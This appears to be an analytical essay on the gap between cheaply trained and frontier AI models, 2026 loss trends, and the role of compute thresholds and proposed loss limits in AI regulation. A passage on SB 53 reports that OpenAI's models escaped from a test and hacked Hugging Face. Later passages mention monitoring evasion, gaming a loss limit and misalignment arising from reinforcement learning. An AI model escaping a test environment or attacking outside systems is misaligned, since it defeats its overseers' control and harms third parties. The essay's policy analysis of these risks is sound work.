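| Open model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142.2 |
| Qwen3-235B (updated) | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
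| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

The best score rose by 6 points in eight months while compute rose by less than half. The lead of the closed models hardly changed over that period. OpenAI's o3 was 5 points above DeepSeek-R1 in May 2025, and GPT-5.2 Pro was 6 points above Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. xAI's Grok 4 scored 147.4 in July 2025 with an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and five months later DeepSeek-V3.2 came within a point of it on less than 1% of that compute, though Epoch AI marks the Grok compute estimate as speculative. Eight months is a short time, but developers who barely increased their training compute kept pace.

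There is also evidence for the inference half of the argument. In February 2026 Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 Flash, which has 35 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion per token. It is small enough to run on a good home computer. It scored 144.9, about the same as Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's largest flagship model in August 2025, which scored 144.7. The interval around Qwen's score is wide (141 to 151), but even the low end is far above GPT-4's score.

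Distillation makes it unclear how much of this progress developers with small budgets made on their own. This doesn't matter to someone who wants to use or misuse a small model, but it matters a great deal for the paper's forecast, because the equations leave distillation out. If frontier companies found a way to stop others from learning from their models, or stopped offering them to the public, the lag could lengthen in a way the equations would not predict.

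Unreleased models bias the comparison in the other direction, making open models look closer to the frontier than they are. The indices rank only models that outsiders can test, and a closed company may finish a model months before releasing it. Mowshowitz points out that the losses OpenAI published in November 2026 include those of an internal model that is clearly ahead of GPT-6.2, the best model it sells.

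If progress at the frontier speeds up, the performance gap can grow even while the time lag stays the same. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5, the best closed model, was already at 60.

### The frontier's loss in 2026

Progress at the frontier seems to have sped up, at least at OpenAI, whose curve gets steeper over time. In the paper's equations, progress slows instead, with the yearly drop in the frontier model's loss shrinking from 0.037 in 2022 to 0.007 in 2026.

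Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models. The lines meet in February 2026, when loss begins to fall about seven times as fast, at 0.156 a year instead of 0.022, even with the internal model left out of the fit. According to Techkoll, METR now puts the speedup at four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted.

If the scaling law did not change, the speed at which loss falls is proportional to the logarithm of the yearly growth in effective compute, so the ratio of the two slopes gives a rough idea of how that growth changed. The paper assumes that effective compute at the frontier grows 14-fold a year. If that was the rate after the break, the sevenfold speed-up implies that the rate before it was only about 1.5-fold. If 14-fold was instead the rate before the break, the rate after it would have to be about a hundred million-fold, which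 is not credible. This suggests that the slow years were unusual and that 2026 was closer to a return to normal.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) proposes essentially this explanation. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements. When it solved the problem around March 2026, it could apply two years of research at once, along with unused computing capacity. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model of that time as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw doesn't claim to know that this explanation is right, but treats it as the default until someone offers a better one.

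Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December, gives this account some support. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less distinct. METR says this is partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. Anthropic therefore had less catching up to do. The two companies use different test data, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared.

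A rival explanation is that AI systems now do much of the research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that additional AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress, and takes this as evidence against the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power will hold progress back. Davidson also attributes part of the recent speed-up to reinforcement learning, which made progress easier. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki expects another burst of advances in training algorithms as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

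nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), is sceptical of the AI-labour explanation on the basis of capability scores. OpenAI's ECI trend roughly doubled in slope in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once. The later change could therefore be the same gain from reinforcement learning reaching Anthropic a year or so after OpenAI, with no need for AI researchers to explain it.

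Improvements in capability scores and loss did not speed up together. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in the best ECI scores to April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was hardly moving. METR suggests that the two differ because some models gain more than others from writing more tokens, but this comes from a preliminary note of 5 December that METR reviewed less than its usual reports. The indices reflect that gain because they let models use tokens flexibly, while loss does not reflect it. If this explanation is right, part of the frontier's progress is available only to those who can pay for the extra tokens.

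Some of the break may also be an artefact. Mowshowitz relays a similar suspicion from the philosopher Toby Ord. He doubts it, but notes that the test sample is small, as OpenAI admits, and that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Ord has also objected that newer models train on more code, which would improve their loss on code in particular. This is less worrying given Ivanov's finding that open models' losses on code, web text and other material correlate strongly. OpenAI's chart plots loss only against date. Plotting it against training compute, as Raschka (2026) requests in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would help to separate scaling from better methods.

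### What a faster frontier does to the gap

The effect of faster algorithmic progress on cheaply trained models depends on how much they benefit from it too. In the paper's equations, the loss gap between the frontier model and the cheaply trained one falls from 0.105 in 2026 to 0.041 in 2031 if algorithmic progress multiplies effective compute by 2.8 a year. If progress becomes twice as fast after 2026, multiplying effective compute by 7.8 a year, the gap in 2031 is 0.019 if both builders benefit and 0.043 if only the frontier builder does.

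The private speed-up does so little harm here because the equations place the frontier model almost at its floor. If the frontier is still well above that floor, as OpenAI's recent progress suggests, a follower can fall far behind. At OpenAI's two rates, a developer who stayed at the old pace would fall behind by another 0.134 every year, which is more than the entire gap the paper's equations give for 2026. A developer who kept up the new pace but remained six months behind would have a constant gap of about 0.08.

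How much other developers benefit depends on which explanation is right. If OpenAI mainly scaled up its training runs, a developer with a fixed budget gets none of that gain, though OpenAI can't repeat it once it has used up its spare capacity. Accumulated research spreads more easily, because methods leak and other people rediscover them. Reasoning models are an encouraging precedent, since open-weight developers were releasing their own by January 2025, within months of OpenAI's first. Gains from AI-assisted research would be the hardest for developers with small budgets to share in. The results could spread like any other method, but producing them takes strong models and a great deal of computing power, and a company can keep both the results and its best models to itself.

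## What would convergence mean for rules based on training compute?

Several laws use training compute to decide which AI models need special oversight. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, although it can argue for an exception. The European Commission can also add models below the threshold. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run.

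Some of these laws add a revenue test. In California, only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have to publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also applies to large frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and will require annual independent audits from 2028.

A developer with $1,000 meets neither kind of test, as lawmakers intended. They aimed the laws at a few rich companies because they assumed those companies would build the most dangerous models. Gundlach and colleagues warn that if cheap models catch up, limits on total compute "may not suffice" to stop frontier capabilities from becoming available to everyone.

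### The governance window

Gundlach and colleagues use the term "governance window" for the period when large developers are still far ahead. Rules can be narrow during this time because only a few companies need watching. Trusted organisations can also gain experience with powerful models and design safety procedures before such models are widespread. But the same lead lets small groups accumulate power and influence.

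The paper doesn't say how long the window lasts, but readers can calculate it from the equations. At the paper's growth rates, the largest training run passes 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025 and costs about $56 million. The table shows how long builders with smaller fixed budgets take to match the resulting model, and how much compute they use when they do.

| Fixed budget | Delay after mid-2025 (years) | Training compute used (FLOP) | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
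|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 8.0 | 2.6 × 10²² | no | no |
| $100,000 | 4.6 | 8.5 × 10²³ | no | no |
| $1 million | 2.9 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | no | no |
| $10 million | 1.3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | yes | no |

The row for $1 million matters more to a regulator than the row for $1,000, because many companies, universities and criminal groups could find $1 million and would need to wait only about three years. These delays assume that every builder gets the full algorithmic gain, a factor of 2.8 a year. If the $1 million builder gets only 1.9, the delay grows to about seven and a half years. Distillation from a frontier model would shorten the delay.

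Gundlach and colleagues also ask whether a safety-minded developer should spend heavily to lengthen the window. A developer that invests much more than everyone else reaches each capability earlier, so it has more time to study it before the public gets it. In the equations, a one-off tenfold increase in spending adds 1.7 years to the developer's lead over a builder on a fixed budget, but only about 10 months against a rival laboratory whose effective compute grows 14-fold a year.

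However, this spending doesn't delay anyone else. A developer with a fixed budget reaches a given capability on the same date however much the leader spends, so the leader gains time only by reaching that capability sooner. That may be worthwhile if the leader uses the time for safety research and keeps its methods and model to itself. If the methods leak, or if others can distil the model, the spending brings forward the date it was meant to prepare for, when others reach the same capability. Rivals may also respond by spending more.

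For companies, the question is whether spending more can protect a lead. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that in the long run nobody can keep a large advantage just by having more capital. Fogelson and colleagues limit this claim to meek metrics, where the gap eventually closes. Investment still protects a lead on mighty metrics, where the gap doesn't close. Whether companies should keep scaling up therefore depends on which kind of performance customers will pay for. If revenue stops growing fast enough to cover the cost of scaling, frontier companies' spending will slow, and the gap in compute may shrink too.

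### A run that stays under the threshold

The paper's equations also show why a fixed compute threshold misses cheap models. In year 0, $1,000 buys 10²⁰ FLOP, a million times less than California's threshold. The builder's effective compute grows 3.92-fold a year, so it makes up that factor of a million in

ln(10⁶) / ln(3.92) ≈ 10.1 years

The model is then as good as one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP and the methods of year 0. Cheaper chips account for a factor of 30 in this improvement, and better algorithms for a factor of 33,000. Only actual operations count under the law, and the training run uses about 3 × 10²¹ of them. The same $1,000 would not buy 10²⁶ actual FLOP until year 41.

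The ten-year figure assumes that small runs receive the full algorithmic gain, and the experiments on scale-dependent progress cast doubt on that. With the lower yearly gains of 1.9 and 1.57 times, matching takes about 14 and 18 years. But at all of these rates, the matching run still uses less compute than the threshold. The builder would need 10²⁶ FLOP only if algorithms stopped improving.

Lawmakers could lower the threshold every year to keep up with better methods. To keep covering models as capable as the first 10²⁶-FLOP model of mid-2025, they would have to cut it to about 6 × 10²³ FLOP by mid-2030. At the paper's prices, a run of that size would cost only $60,000, so the law would apply to many small companies and university groups. To cover only the few largest developers, lawmakers would have to raise the threshold as the frontier's compute grows, so a single threshold can't serve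 both aims for long.

### What a threshold is for

Whether this counts as a failure depends on the threshold's purpose. Defenders usually say it works as a first filter. Regulators can estimate compute before a training run starts, from the number of chips and how long they will run, whereas capabilities can be tested only once a model exists. A high threshold spares small developers the paperwork. Models above it get a closer look, and the safeguards they need can then be based on the test results.

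A compute threshold can still work as a filter of this kind if models converge. Better algorithms widen access, but they also help whoever has the most chips, so new capabilities should still appear first in the largest training runs, as they always do in the paper's equations. By watching those runs, a regulator can learn what cheaper models will be able to do some years later and use the delay to prepare defences. The threshold can't stop those capabilities from spreading later.

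The filter relies on the most capable models being those trained with the most compute, and evidence from December 2026 casts doubt on this. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), these include some that advanced the frontier and some that used considerably less compute. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expects AI systems to find more of them.

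This is a more immediate problem for a 10²⁶ threshold than anything someone with $1,000 might build, because it concerns one of today's leading companies. It may not extend to that company's best models. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the forum user Vladimir_Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more compute. If so, the threshold still covers those models but misses strong ones just below them.

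Rules based on training compute already faced a real case in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. McCandlish said that relying only on the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations had left the incident outside regulation. The incident was reportable under the EU AI Act, as Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, though future incidents may not be.

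Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers. IT之家 reports that the company expects this to affect it more than most competitors because it believes it trains models more efficiently. The lower threshold would cover more of the frontier, but perhaps not for long. Epoch AI estimates that the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 was trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, though it was only 6 points behind the best closed model of its time.

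McCandlish therefore wants regulators to consider a model's actual capabilities and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a single training run. Gundlach and colleagues suggest instead that governments will need either far more capacity to monitor and safeguard AI systems or new things to regulate, such as data, algorithms and research breakthroughs.

"Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth" doesn't explain how rules on training methods would work. Methods would be harder to regulate than chips, which a government can count, because a method may be a few pages of text that anyone can copy and several groups may discover independently. Restricting publication would slow the algorithmic progress that developers with fixed budgets depend on, so they would take longer to catch up with the frontier. It would also hide that progress from outside safety researchers and strengthen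 the companies that already have the methods.

Some proposals for international agreements do the opposite. One, called Plan A, would publish algorithmic advances and rely on monitoring every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. backslashN worries that Anthropic's disclosure undermines this, because clusters too small to be monitored may soon be large enough, if they aren't already. Another commenter concludes that covert projects would be easier than the plan assumes, so a pause could not last as long. Vladimir_Nesov is less alarmed and guesses that a model at the level of Fable 5 would still take about 10²⁶ FLOP to train with the newest methods. That guess rests on estimates of model size and efficiency that Anthropic has not confirmed.

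### Fixed dangers and relative advantages

Some harms become possible once a model passes a certain level of capability, and further improvement adds little. Fogelson and colleagues give as examples automating a phishing campaign, reproducing a known software vulnerability and guiding a novice through key steps towards a biological or chemical weapon. If cheaply trained models keep improving, they will eventually pass the same level and make these harms possible too, even if the frontier is far ahead.

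Other harms depend on scale or on the opponent. An attacker gains from hitting more targets, working faster and adapting to active defenders, and none of these has an obvious upper limit. Here a frontier model may keep its advantage over a cheaply trained one, which would help whichever side has the frontier model. Fogelson and colleagues caution that attack and defence may require different skills. One model may be better at finding vulnerabilities while another is better at patching them, so the spread of a capability doesn't by itself determine whether attackers or defenders benefit.

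Regulators can also misjudge a harm by measuring only how often it happens. Suppose models misbehave half as often each year, but each incident does three times as much damage as the year before because the models are more capable. The expected damage then grows by 50% a year, even though the rate of misbehaviour tends to zero.

The same distinction applies to export controls, with which the United States limits other countries' access to advanced chips. Suppose that two countries start level and that controls hold the growth of one country's effective compute to 7-fold a year, while the other's continues at 14-fold. The controls then delay the restricted country from reaching a dangerous capability but don't prevent it. If the leader reaches the capability after five years, the restricted country reaches it 1.8 years later. If the leader takes ten years, the delay is 3.6 years.

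The same controls do more when relative strength matters, as in a contest between cyber attackers and defenders. After ten years the leader has about a thousand times as much effective compute, and the ratio doubles every year. On a metric that rises with the logarithm of compute, its lead keeps growing. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that compute controls can sustain a lasting gap in such cases, but only delay catching up where performance has a ceiling. This conclusion assumes that the restricted country's chips and methods keep improving exponentially, even if more slowly. Controls that stopped its progress completely would be a permanent barrier, but stopping it seems hard when methods spread through publications and open-weight models.

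Whether the spread of strong models makes the world more dangerous also depends on how many misaligned systems (ones that pursue goals their developers didn't intend) it takes to cause a catastrophe. If one is enough, the least safe model that anyone can run determines the risk, and every additional builder adds to it. If many well-behaved systems can contain a few misaligned ones, wide access may make the world safer. Fogelson and colleagues describe both possibilities and don't choose between them.

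### Limits on loss

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed that loss, or the closely related measure perplexity, help set safety standards shared by all developers. Such standards would account for better algorithms. Developers would jointly set "common limits", using perplexity alongside other measures. None of them would train a model past a limit before methods for understanding and overseeing AI systems had reached a milestone specified for it. One such milestone could be a successor to today's monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

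A limit on loss would fix the flaw in the worked example. It would treat a run of 3 × 10²¹ FLOP with new methods the same as a run of 10²⁶ FLOP with old ones, because both reach the same loss. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who considers perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" because much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently.

But two companies' losses are hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Each token is then easier to predict, which lowers the loss per token without making the model better. If one model has a loss of 0.90, an equally good model that uses 30% more tokens for the same text has a loss of 0.69, which is within the range of 0.68 to 0.70 where Pachocki expects further transformative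 capabilities. Measuring loss per character would remove this distortion, though the companies would still have to agree on a test text that none of them had trained on.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic welcomed the idea in December but listed three drawbacks, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarises. Because loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, a limit on loss alone would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

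A developer could also easily cheat by changing its training so that the measured loss gets worse while the model stays just as capable. Larsen and colleagues make the same objection with the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model could be extremely capable, yet it would have a high loss on ordinary text. They still think loss is harder to manipulate than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because loss is at least a concrete number.

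The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. This seems the most serious of the three drawbacks, because pushing companies towards a riskier method could do harm even if they all obeyed the limit, while evasion would only make the limit ineffective.

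Larsen and colleagues examined a simple version, in which developers train no model with a lower loss than today's for at least a few months. They thought it would be good, though less so than other ways of slowing development, and that it could be part of a better scheme. Its benefit would depend on who joined. If the leading companies stopped and everyone else continued at the same pace, the best open-weight models would reach the leaders' level on the general index in about four months. They might take longer if much of their progress comes from distilling frontier models.

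Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is accelerating AI research. These would catch a model like o3, and they are closer to the dangers that the limits are meant to prevent. But developers can measure them only on a model that already exists, whereas they can forecast loss from scaling laws, so a limit on loss could stop a training run before it starts.
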